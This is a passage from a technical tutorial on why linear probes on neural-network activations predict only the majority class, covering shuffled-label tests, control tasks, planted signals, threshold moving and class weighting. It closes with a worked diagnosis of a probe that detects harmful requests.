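The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. A probe that clearly beats it on held-out data must have used its input, but a less accurate probe can still be useful, as the Qwen results showed. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to sort 37 photographs of emeralds into three grades. Always guessing the most common grade would be right for 21 of them, or 56.8%. A logistic probe on the image network SigLIP2 was right for only 48.6%, yet its AUROC, averaged over the grades, was 0.735.

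The same kind of probe, trained on random numbers instead of the embeddings, had an accuracy of 56.8%, exactly what always guessing the majority class would score, and an AUROC of 0.474. The SigLIP2 probe had a lower accuracy, so accuracy alone would make random numbers look better than SigLIP2.

### Shuffled labels

A high score can also be luck, especially with few examples and many features. To estimate how often luck alone would do as well, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the score, many times over. The permutation p-value is

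p = (1 + m) / (1 + M)

where M is the number of shuffled runs and m is the number that score at least as high as the run with real labels.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses this formula for a probe that predicts whether Llama-3.3-70B will respond to a prompt with a clarifying question. The probe had 8,192 features but only 100 examples, 42 of them positive. From layer 16 onwards, balanced accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffled runs, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest value that 200 runs can produce.

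Shuffled runs are a better reference than a theoretical value of 0.5 because the evaluation procedure can itself be biased. Hackett and colleagues tested each photograph with a probe trained on the other 36. Suppose a researcher did the same with 1,000 items, 70 of them positive, and the probe could learn only the class frequencies. The 999 training items would include 69 positives when the test item was positive and 70 when it was negative. Every positive would therefore get a slightly lower probability than every negative, and the AUROC over all items would be 0 instead of 0.5. Shuffled runs have the same bias, so the comparison remains fair.

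The researcher should shuffle the test labels as well as the training labels. If a single feature carries a strong signal, a probe trained on shuffled labels gives that feature a weight with a random sign. In the running example, the working probe would then have an AUROC on the real test labels of 0.983 in about half the runs and 0.017 in the rest.

Ties matter even more for a collapsed probe, because its balanced accuracy is 0.5 with the real labels and in all 200 shuffled runs. Counting ties, as the formula does, gives p = 1. Code that counts only strictly higher scores would give p = 1/201, making the collapsed probe look as significant as the one on Llama.

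Shuffling can also preserve some of the label structure, to test whether that structure explains the score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole label sequences from one input to another, which preserves any information a token's position gives about its label. On three tasks, the accuracy expected from position alone was 0.5000, 0.2423 and 0.1771, and the average control accuracies were within about 0.002 of these values. Probes trained on the real labels scored 1.000 or very close to it on two tasks and at least 0.938 on the third. Without these high scores, the control results would prove little, because collapsed probes can also score at a baseline.

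### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reveals what a representation contains or simply learns the task. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the 45 real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so if "dog" was given the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic meaning, but a probe can learn them by memorising words.

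They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for ELMo's first layer, in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Shallow, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Shallow, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large shallow probe learned the arbitrary tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

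A collapsed probe would have a selectivity near zero. The control tags have about the same frequencies as the real ones, so always predicting the most common tag is about equally accurate on both tasks. Low selectivity can therefore come from a probe that learns almost anything or from one that learns nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, links it to the first problem, where the probe may have exploited spurious features. The accuracies on the two tasks show which problem it is. Both are above 90% for the large shallow probe, and both equal the share of the most common tag for a collapsed probe.

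Control accuracy can serve as a rough positive control. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe correctly predicted 71.2% of the arbitrary tags because ELMo's activations contain enough information to identify words. If a probe on similar activations does no better than always predicting the most common tag, it has probably failed to train.

This use of control tasks is consistent with a criticism of them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model and found that it reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels keep the representation from contributing to the control score. The representation does contribute if the activations identify the word and the label depends only on the word.

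Researchers can adapt control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

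### Untrained networks and simpler inputs

An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights. If a probe does equally well on both, its score is not evidence that the network learned the property during training.

Shahi, Aristimunha and Delorme (2026), in *EEGDash Corpus*, retrained a network for EEG recordings on public data and tested linear probes on seven tasks. They rescaled balanced accuracy (BA) so that chance is 0 for any number of classes K:

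(BA − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The retrained network averaged 0.331 and the version its developers had released averaged 0.333. An untrained network with random weights averaged 0.200, about 60% of the retrained network's score. On a task about emotions, the untrained network scored 0.162, higher than one of the two retrained versions, which scored 0.149.

The 0.200 score is also evidence that the probing procedure can learn something from this architecture's features, since a collapsed probe would score 0 on this scale. If an untrained network scored well above chance and the trained one did not, the probe itself would be suspect, because training can change the scale of the features.

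In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested probes on pretrained and untrained versions of a network called REVE. On recordings from people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.667 on the untrained version and 0.570 on the pretrained one. Pretraining may have removed useful information, or the probes may have suited the random features better. For detecting seizures, the pretrained version scored higher, at 0.793 compared with 0.691 for the untrained one.

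Another baseline skips the network and uses simple features of the input, such as text length or the strength of a brain signal at different frequencies. It tests whether such features are enough to match the probe's score. On the dementia task, Zare's simple features reached 0.734, while the best probes on five pretrained networks ranged from 0.527 to 0.677. The recordings therefore contained information that the probes did not fully recover, but this comparison cannot show whether the networks had discarded it. On the seizure task, REVE scored 5.4 points higher than the stronger set of simple features (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 11.2).

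A small model can serve as a similar control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which was given the prompts but had not generated the responses. Its balanced accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and even the small model represents this. The difference of 0.15 is therefore better evidence about the large model's own state than its score alone, though the large model may also have extracted more detail from the prompts.

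### Why a collapsed probe passes these controls

The table applies the shuffled-label control to the running example, which has 70 positives among 1,000 test items. The labels are shuffled in both the training and test data. The second row shows the probe whose useful feature varies so little that scikit-learn's default penalty keeps the feature's weight tiny. The third row shows a shallow probe whose hidden units all output zero.

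| Situation | Balanced accuracy, real labels | Balanced accuracy, shuffled | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working probe | 0.867 | about 0.50 | 0.983 | about 0.50 |
| Informative feature, tiny weight | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.983 | about 0.50 |
| Informative features, all hidden units off | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Constant features | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
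| Varying features with no signal | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |

In every row except the first, balanced accuracy is the same or nearly the same with real and shuffled labels. A researcher who treats the difference between the two scores as the amount of information in the activations would conclude that there is none, even though the features in the second and third rows are informative. Plain accuracy would give the same impression, because it is 0.930 with either set of labels.

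Using AUROC for the control reveals a difference of about 0.48 in the second row, but it does not help with the third, because a constant output contains no ranking. The only sign of a failed probe there is that the AUROC is exactly 0.500 in every run. With a sound probe on uninformative features, it would vary between shuffled runs with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A table of averages rounded to two decimals would hide this difference in variation.

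The other negative controls have the same weakness. If the same fault affects the probes on the trained and untrained networks, both score at chance, and the trained network appears to have learned nothing. If the probe fails only on the trained network, simple features look better than the network's activations.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures a test by its null acceptance rate, the share of empty candidates it accepts, and its positive acceptance rate, the share of genuine candidates it accepts. A collapsed probe scores zero on both, which is perfect for the first rate but means that it accepts no genuine candidates. In one of the paper's experiments, on simplified descriptions of physical systems, the tests rejected all 72 empty candidates and accepted all 24 genuine ones. When a method estimated the genuine descriptions from data, the tests accepted only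 17 of 24. The rejections alone would not have shown that the tests missed some genuine cases.

### Known properties and planted signals

The most direct positive control uses the same activations with different labels. In the running example, the researcher could label the 1,000 prompts by a topic that the network certainly represents and that covers about 7% of them. The layer, token position, preprocessing and training procedure should stay the same. If the probe again labels every prompt negative, its failure on the original property is not evidence that the property is missing from the activations.

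The positive class should be as rare in the control as in the real task. When the classes are equal in size, even the probe with the tiny weight labels most items correctly, so a balanced control would not reveal its failure.

Sometimes no property is certain to be present, or the researcher wants to know how weak a signal the probe could detect. The solution is to plant one. A simple way is to add a fixed vector to the activations of all positive examples, in both the training and test data:

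x′ = x + a·u

Here u is a unit vector and a is the size of the shift. Dividing a by the standard deviation of the activations along u gives the distance between the class means in standard deviations. If the activations are normally distributed along u and nothing else separates the classes, the best linear probe along u gives the following results for 70 positives and 930 negatives.

| Planted distance (standard deviations) | AUROC | Positives found (of 70) | False alarms |
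|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | about 27 | about 10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | about 52 | about 8 |

For a distance of 1, even a perfect probe labels almost everything negative at the default threshold. The researcher should therefore compare the probe's AUROC with the best possible value instead of expecting many positive predictions.

The planted signal must also have a realistic scale. If the suspected feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.03 is 3 standard deviations, and the probe with the default penalty will miss it. The same probe would find every positive if the shift were 3, or 300 standard deviations, but that wouldn't show whether it could detect the real signal.

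*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for studying DNA and RNA sequences, simulates labels from a logistic model on five real features and checks that the analysis recovers those five. Planting the signal in the labels leaves the features' scales and correlations unchanged, so the control tests the procedure on the data it will have to handle. The paper treats a null result as informative only if the analysis recovers a planted effect of similar size.

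Planting signals of several strengths in the data shows which signals a negative result can rule out. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) added a known signal at five strengths and reran its entire analysis each time. Detection became reliable at a calibrated strength of 0.710, but the corresponding component in the real data measured only 0.092. The paper therefore makes no claim about signals below 0.710. The planted signal was linear, so this limit applies only to linear signals.

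A control can also check that a method responds by the right amount. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) relies on an estimate of how fast a network's loss grows in a given direction. Before using the estimate, the researchers planted one direction where the loss grows as the square of the distance and another where it grows as the fourth power. The method returned exponents of 2.00 and 4.00. They say that when the result is an absence, such a control separates a real absence from "a broken estimator".

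### Controls in a failed graph model

Rabby and Auer used several positive controls on the network that gave nearly the same prediction for 4,000 scientific papers. The network had to find each paper's hidden part, and it scored 0.00 bits on a scale where 0 is chance and about 14.4 is perfect. Averaging the features of each paper's visible parts scored 14.28 without training, and a keyword search scored 14.34. A separate network trained on the same text features scored 14.22 with the same scoring code. These results showed that the task was solvable and that the scoring code could detect a success. The separate network differed from the failed one in both inputs and design, so its success alone could not show which of these had caused the failure.

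An earlier version of their software reported a positive control that matched the failed network to four decimal places, because it was comparing the same configuration with itself. The software now rejects any control whose score is within 0.001 bits of the model's. A similar mistake is easy to make with probes, for example if a script loads saved weights instead of fitting a new probe.

Their software also spends about 20 seconds running 20 checks before it measures anything. A linear probe must score above 0.90 on separable labels and about 0.5 on random ones. A classifier that always predicts the majority class must have a balanced accuracy of 0.500 on data split 95 to 5. These checks catch errors in the code, but they use synthetic data, so they cannot show whether the training procedure suits a particular network's activations.

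### Refitting the same data in another way

Controls with other labels show whether the procedure can work, while fitting the original labels in another way can show directly that the signal is there. The easiest way is to standardise the activations and retrain the probe. In the running example, this turns the probe with the tiny weight into the working probe. If the score does not improve, the training may still have other faults, such as a learning rate or penalty that is still unsuitable.

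Some readouts need no iterative training at all, so they have no learning rate and cannot stop too early.

**Nearest class mean.** This method averages the training activations of each class and gives a new item the label of the nearer average. The score is

(μ⁺ − μ⁻)·x − ½(‖μ⁺‖² − ‖μ⁻‖²)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means, and the label is positive if the score is above zero. Because the method ignores how common each class is, imbalance alone cannot make it predict only the majority. On the feature that barely varies, it finds about 65 of the 70 positives, with about 62 false alarms. Adding 999 irrelevant features and standardising them all would lower its AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.82, still far above chance. The method uses the same weights as the difference-of-means probe described earlier, so it too needs standardised features.

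**k-nearest neighbours** finds the k training items closest to a new one and predicts their most common label. It has no weights to fit, but it may still predict the majority class for every item if k is too large. With 70 positives in the training data, positives can never be a majority when k is 140 or more. The share of positive neighbours is therefore a better score than the predicted label. The method can also detect patterns that no weighted sum can, so its success does not prove that a linear probe should have worked.

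**Ridge regression.** This fits the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. If the columns of X and the labels y have their means subtracted, the weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

A computer can solve ridge regression in one step, but the effect of the penalty still depends on the scale of the features. With λ = 1 and the feature that barely varies, a typical positive gets a prediction of about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 would again label every item negative. Even with no penalty, only about 17 of the 70 positives would exceed 0.5. The AUROC would be 0.98 in both cases, so ridge regression is a useful check only if the researcher looks at the ranking.

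*From Behavior to Mechanism* compared two such readouts on its 100 prompts, fitting each on one half and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. The difference between the class means had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96, and ridge regression had 0.96 and 0.91. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82 for the class means and 0.29 for ridge regression. With so few examples, the simplest readout was nearly as accurate and more stable.

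### What the outcomes imply

If a probe labels every item negative, a researcher can apply the same training procedure to a positive control and try other readouts for the original property on standardised features. Depending on the results, these checks can support either a failed probe or an uninformative representation as the explanation.

| Original procedure on the positive control | Other readouts on the original property | Most likely explanation |
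|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeed | The procedure failed, and the activations contain the signal |
| Fails | Fail | The activations may be constant or wrongly extracted, so the signal remains untested |
| Succeeds | Succeed | The procedure works for the control but misses this signal, perhaps because its scale is smaller |
| Succeeds | Fail | The activations have no signal as strong and as easy to read as the control's |

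The last row is the best evidence for an uninformative representation, but it depends on how well the control matches the target. For every network, Zare's probes identified which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to about 0.5 when the labels were shuffled. As a positive control, this result would show that the probes can learn. But the datasets differed in equipment, processing and patients, so the signal was far stronger than any sign of dementia is likely to be, and a procedure could detect it easily and still miss the disease.

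A control can be too easy in other ways. Its signal may lie in a direction with a large spread, where even a strong penalty has little effect, or appear in hundreds of features at once. The control may also have more training examples. A researcher who plants the signal can adjust each of these, but still has to guess what the real signal would look like.

### The failed probe on Pythia-70M

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports a probe failure that such controls could have explained. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the words of each biography. They trained it with AdamW for one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.01.

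A probe trained on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses reached 93.0% accuracy on the next-to-last layer. The researchers used this layer because they could not fit a probe on the last layer that did better than chance, "for unclear reasons". The same appendix also describes results from the last layer as only "slightly worse", so it is not clear how consistent the failure was. The paper does not report whether the failed probe predicted a single class.

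A lack of information seems unlikely, because the last layer adds its output to the activations it receives and would have had to remove or hide the difference between the professions. In the training data for the paper's main classifier, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a probe could also have succeeded on that data by detecting gender.

Poor scaling is a plausible alternative explanation. The paper reports that vectors for individual keywords, taken from the next-to-last layer, were extremely similar until the researchers subtracted their mean. If the last layer also has a large shared mean, AdamW's steps could be too big. Pythia-70M has 512 activations per token, so if their means had an average size of 5, a step of 0.01 in every weight could move all the logits together by as much as 26. Training might then end with every biography on the same side of the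 threshold, which gives 50% accuracy when the classes are equal. The paper does not report the means or spreads needed to test this.

The most useful control would be to standardise the same last-layer activations and refit the probe with the same labels. An accuracy near 90% would show that the information was present and that the original procedure had failed to use it. If accuracy stayed at chance, two further controls would be to classify by nearest class mean and to test the probe on labels simulated from the last layer's own features. Lost information would be a credible explanation only if the probe recovered the simulated labels but still failed on the professions. The probe's success on the next-to-last layer is not a substitute for this test, because a learning rate that suits one layer may be far too large for the next.

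## Which repair fits which cause?

A probe that labels everything negative may need different activations, retraining or only a new threshold. A repair meant for one cause can leave another in place or hide it. Some probes need no repair, because even a sound probe may rarely predict a rare property.

### How often a sound probe predicts a rare class

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution within each class, with equal variances, and its AUROC is 0.90. The class means are then d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.90), or about 1.81, standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe's probabilities are correct, the share of positives above the default threshold of 0.5 is

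Φ( d/2 − ln((1 − π)/π) / d )

where π is the prevalence of positives. The table compares this threshold with one equal to the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Positives caught at 0.5 | Positives caught at the prevalence | Share of alarms that are right at the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 82% | 25% |
| 1% | 5% | 82% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 82% | 0.4% |

On the 1,000 test items, this probe would find about 21 of the 70 positives at a threshold of 0.5, with 9 false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a test set with 70 positives would have 69,930 negatives, and there is about an 80% chance that the probe would label none of the items positive. Its confusion matrix would then look like a collapse to the majority class, although its AUROC would still be 0.90.

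Simulations in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) are consistent with this. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data in which the best possible AUROC was about 0.75. At 1% prevalence and a threshold of 0.5, the models caught a median of 0% of positives. In real data on ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, the same threshold caught about 30% of the malignant ones.

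### Moving the threshold

If the probabilities are correct, the best threshold depends only on how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives it from the costs. When correct answers cost nothing, it is

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A threshold of 0.5 treats both errors as equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

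A probe's probabilities are often wrong, so choosing the threshold on labelled validation data is safer. According to scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, the library can do this by cross-validation, and it maximises balanced accuracy by default. The guide warns against tuning on the classifier's training data because this risks overfitting.

Developers can also weight false alarms more heavily than misses. Kramár and colleagues wanted their monitor almost never to flag harmless requests, so they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and miss rates a weight of 5.

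A different adjustment is necessary when the training data have a different prevalence from the data the probe will meet. If π is the training prevalence and π′ the new one, the corrected logit is

new logit = old logit − ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(π′ / (1 − π′))

For example, suppose a probe trained on equal classes gives an item a probability of 0.80. If only 7% of real items are positive, correcting for this lowers the logit by 2.59 and the probability to 0.23. Elkan proves an equivalent formula for probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker address the same problem in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It arises, for instance, in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many patients and healthy people to include.

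With many classes, a researcher can subtract τ ln πₖ from the logit of each class k, where πₖ is the class's share of the training data, and predict the class with the highest result. Setting τ = 1 removes the advantage common classes get from their frequency. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes this method for a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest. At τ = 1, the adjustment would raise the rarest species' logit by 7.2 relative to that of the most common species.

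A single wrong intercept can also make a classifier with many classes predict only one of them. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale*, adjusted how steeply each class's score responded to an image's features, which also changed the classes' intercepts. In one case, one class's intercept rose from 0.4 to 79, and the classifier predicted that class for every image. Cross-entropy rose from 2.25 to 72.34. Restoring the original intercepts, without changing the features, lowered it to 2.15 and made the predictions vary again.

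### What a new threshold cannot repair

Moving the threshold does not change how the probe ranks the items. *proxymate* (2026) includes a proof that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, including prevalence correction and any other shift of the logit. A probe with an AUROC of 0.5 therefore needs new features or new training.

The prevalence correction also assumes that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, describe a case where this assumption seems to have failed. They trained a probe to tell whether a video model had seen enough of a video to answer a question, then applied it unchanged to another benchmark. Its AUROC there was 0.748, but it called 99.28% of the video windows "ready" when only 13% were, so its accuracy was 0.138.

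In the training data, 68.8% of windows were ready. Correcting for the change in prevalence would lower every logit by 2.69, but this would reduce the average score only from 0.94 to about 0.51. The activations had probably shifted as well. Ben-Ami and colleagues instead refitted the intercept on eight labelled videos, and accuracy rose to 0.865.

This repair is less complete than it sounds, because always answering "not ready" would have scored 0.869, and even the best possible threshold reached only 0.868. The new threshold mainly stopped the probe from labelling everything "ready". Choosing the threshold to maximise Youden's J instead gave an accuracy of 0.696. On test sets with equal classes, where the original threshold was already nearly right, refitting it on eight videos reduced accuracy.

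A good threshold can also stop working when the language model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, the rate fell to half or less, making the probe more permissive than intended. When the rate at least doubled or halved, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so checking AUROC would have missed the problem.

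Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold. This requires no new harmful prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, for example, setting the threshold at roughly the tenth-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But the share of harmful prompts that the probe still catches cannot be measured from harmless prompts alone.

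### Class weights and resampling

Many researchers respond to imbalance by weighting the loss. The usual "balanced" weights are N/(2n₊) for positives and N/(2n₋) for negatives, where N is the number of examples and n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes. With 70 positives and 930 negatives, the weights are 7.14 and 0.54, so each class has a total weight of 500. Resampling has a similar aim. Undersampling discards negatives, oversampling repeats positives, and SMOTE creates artificial positives between existing ones.

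For a probe with accurate probabilities, rebalancing the classes has roughly the same effect as changing the threshold. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negative training examples by t/(1 − t) makes a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 decide as it would have with a threshold of t. For t = 0.07, the factor is 0.075, which reduces 930 negatives to 70. Elkan recommends training on the original data and setting the threshold afterwards, though the argument concerns Bayesian classifiers and decision trees rather than probes.

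Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE for logistic regression. None of them raised AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. At 1% prevalence, resampling made the logits too high by at least 4.5, close to the 4.6 that the prevalence formula predicts for a change from 1% to 50%. Refitting the intercept on the original data removed this error. Moving the threshold instead of resampling gave a similar balance between misses and false alarms without distorting the probabilities.

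If a collapsed probe's inputs are constant, balanced weights move its best prediction from the prevalence to exactly 0.5 for every item. Scikit-learn predicts "positive" only when the logit is above zero, so an exact tie gives "negative". In practice, the solver stops with the logit slightly above or below zero, and this tiny error determines the label for all 1,000 items, so accuracy is either 0.070 or 0.930. If rounding makes the inputs differ slightly, the items may fall on both sides of zero, and accuracy may be anywhere in between.

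After class weighting, the probe is still collapsed, but its accuracy may no longer equal the majority share. An accuracy of 0.52, for example, looks like the result of a weak probe rather than a broken one. Balanced accuracy and AUROC remain near 0.5. The weighted training loss stays near ln 2, or 0.693, which is now the baseline for the loss instead of the label entropy of 0.254.

Balanced weights change the predicted labels if the inputs contain a signal. For the feature that barely varies, with scikit-learn's default penalty, the weighted probe would correctly label about 65 of the 70 positives, with about 62 false positives. But the penalty is still far too strong, which the confusion matrix no longer shows. A typical positive would get a probability of 0.526 and a typical negative 0.474.

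### Matching the repair to the cause

The table lists the evidence for each cause and the repair that fits it.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant inputs | One distinct vector, identical logits | Re-extract the activations from a suitable token | Class weights, a new threshold, longer training |
| Offsets or very unequal scales | Some features have far larger means or spreads than others, and the loss stalls or jumps | Standardise the features and refit | A larger learning rate |
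| Penalty too strong or training too short | Good ranking, but the highest probabilities are far too low | Weaken the penalty or train longer | Averaging over more seeds |
| Rare class, sound probe | Good ranking and accurate probabilities, few above 0.5 | Move the threshold on validation data | Refitting with the same settings |
| New data differ from the training data | Good results on held-out data, one label on the new data | Correct for prevalence, or set a new threshold on the new data | Tuning on the old validation set |
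| Too few positives | AUROC much higher in training than on held-out data, and rising as positives are added | Collect more positives | Repeating the same positives |
| No readable signal | Other readouts fail, but the procedure succeeds on a comparable positive control | Accept the negative result | Any further tuning |

A probe can have several faults at once, so the order of repairs matters. New activations require a new fit, and every new fit changes the logits, so the threshold should be adjusted last.

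Trying more random seeds rarely helps much. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the best validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered their weighted test error by a median of only 0.003. Replacing the simplest linear probe with the best design lowered it by 0.039.

### Evidence on rare classes

Positives can be hard to collect, so it helps to know how few are enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on Gemma-2-9b processing emails from Enron-Spam, and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answering questions from the MASK benchmark honestly or dishonestly. They compared training on a few positives and many negatives with training on equal numbers of both. The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the average score of the five best types of probe. Recall is the share of positives the probe catches when it flags 1% of negatives.

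| Test data | Negatives in training | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam | 1,750 | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron-Spam | 1,750 | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 340 | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 340 | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, probe trained on Enron-Spam | 1,750 | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam, probe trained on Enron-Spam | 1,750 | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

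The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, so undersampling would have discarded useful data. The benefit did not clearly extend to text messages. These results compare two ways of training and do not measure how well either probe worked. Neither score depends on the default threshold.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam. Doubling the positives with these emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Increasing the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated emails. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that their results for a simple concept like spam may not hold for complex misbehaviour.

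For their linear probes, weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling. This does not contradict van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who used at most 24 predictors and did not test weighting. A language model has thousands of features, and giving positives more weight may change how a penalised probe ranks items when it has only a few positives.

The Geneformer head that missed a rare cell type was one of several weak classifier heads. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that the linear probe had a higher F1 than the best classifier head for all three networks, on both cell types that were hard to separate. With scGPT, for instance, the probe scored 0.465 on one of these types and the best head scored 0.329. The probes had high recall but many false alarms, which balanced weights tend to produce, so part of the difference may come from the threshold.

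In *Probe, Don't Prompt*, the probe for news sources was useful only after several choices changed. Of the 49 sources, one appears in 1,190 of the 2,556 queries, 26 appear in fewer than 20 each, and the rarest appears in two. A middle-layer probe that read only the last token and was trained without class weights did not beat a simple search for the sources' names, which got the exact set of sources right for 88.0% of queries.

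The final probe used an early layer, averaged the activations over all tokens and weighted the classes, and it reached 90.9%. The layer and the averaging probably mattered a lot, because queries usually contain the source's name, which can appear anywhere. The study does not report the effect of the class weights alone. The tuned thresholds were between 0.70 and 0.80, which is consistent with the fact that balanced weights tend to inflate probabilities.

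The repaired probe was still no better than the name search on rare sources. Its macro F1 was 0.892, while the name search scored 0.942. The probe's overall advantage came from queries whose correct answer was "no source". On the remaining queries, the probe scored 90.6% and the name search 90.8%. For the rarest sources, searching for the name may be the better method.

### A constructed diagnosis

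This constructed case uses numbers from the running example. A researcher trains a linear probe to detect harmful requests, using scikit-learn's default settings and 1,000 prompts, 70 of them harmful. On the test set, the confusion matrix shows 930 true negatives, 70 false negatives and no positive predictions. The researcher sets the test set aside and finds the same result on a validation set with the same composition.

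All 1,000 logits are −2.59, the log odds of a 7% prevalence, so no threshold can separate the items. The saved training activations are all the same vector because the extraction script read the first token, which is identical in every prompt. Balanced class weights might have turned 70 misses into 930 false alarms without fixing the extraction error.

The researcher extracts the activations again, this time from the last token of the chat template, which comes after the user's request. Although the vectors now differ, the new probe still labels everything negative. Its AUROC is 0.983, but its highest probabilities are far too low, which means its weights are too small.

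The cause is a single informative feature that barely varies, combined with a default penalty that keeps its weight close to zero. Lowering the threshold would give good labels, but the probabilities would still be wrong, and a small change in the activations could undo the repair. So the researcher standardises the feature and refits the probe, which now correctly flags about 52 of the 70 harmful requests, with 8 false alarms. With shuffled labels, the AUROC drops to about 0.5.

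The last step is to set the threshold. The researcher considers a missed harmful request ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.091. The probabilities are accurate enough on the validation data to use this value. The table shows the expected results at each stage for 1,000 items.

| Stage | Harmful requests found (of 70) | False alarms | Accuracy | AUROC | Log loss |
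|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0 | 0 | 0.930 | 0.500 | 0.254 |
| New activations | 0 | 0 | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.250 |
| Standardised feature | 52 | 8 | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.073 |
| Threshold of 0.091 | 64 | 52 | 0.942 | 0.983 | 0.073 |

Re-extracting the activations changed AUROC the most but changed none of the predicted labels. Moving the threshold lowered accuracy but was worth doing, because the weighted error total fell from 188 to 112 when each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 10.
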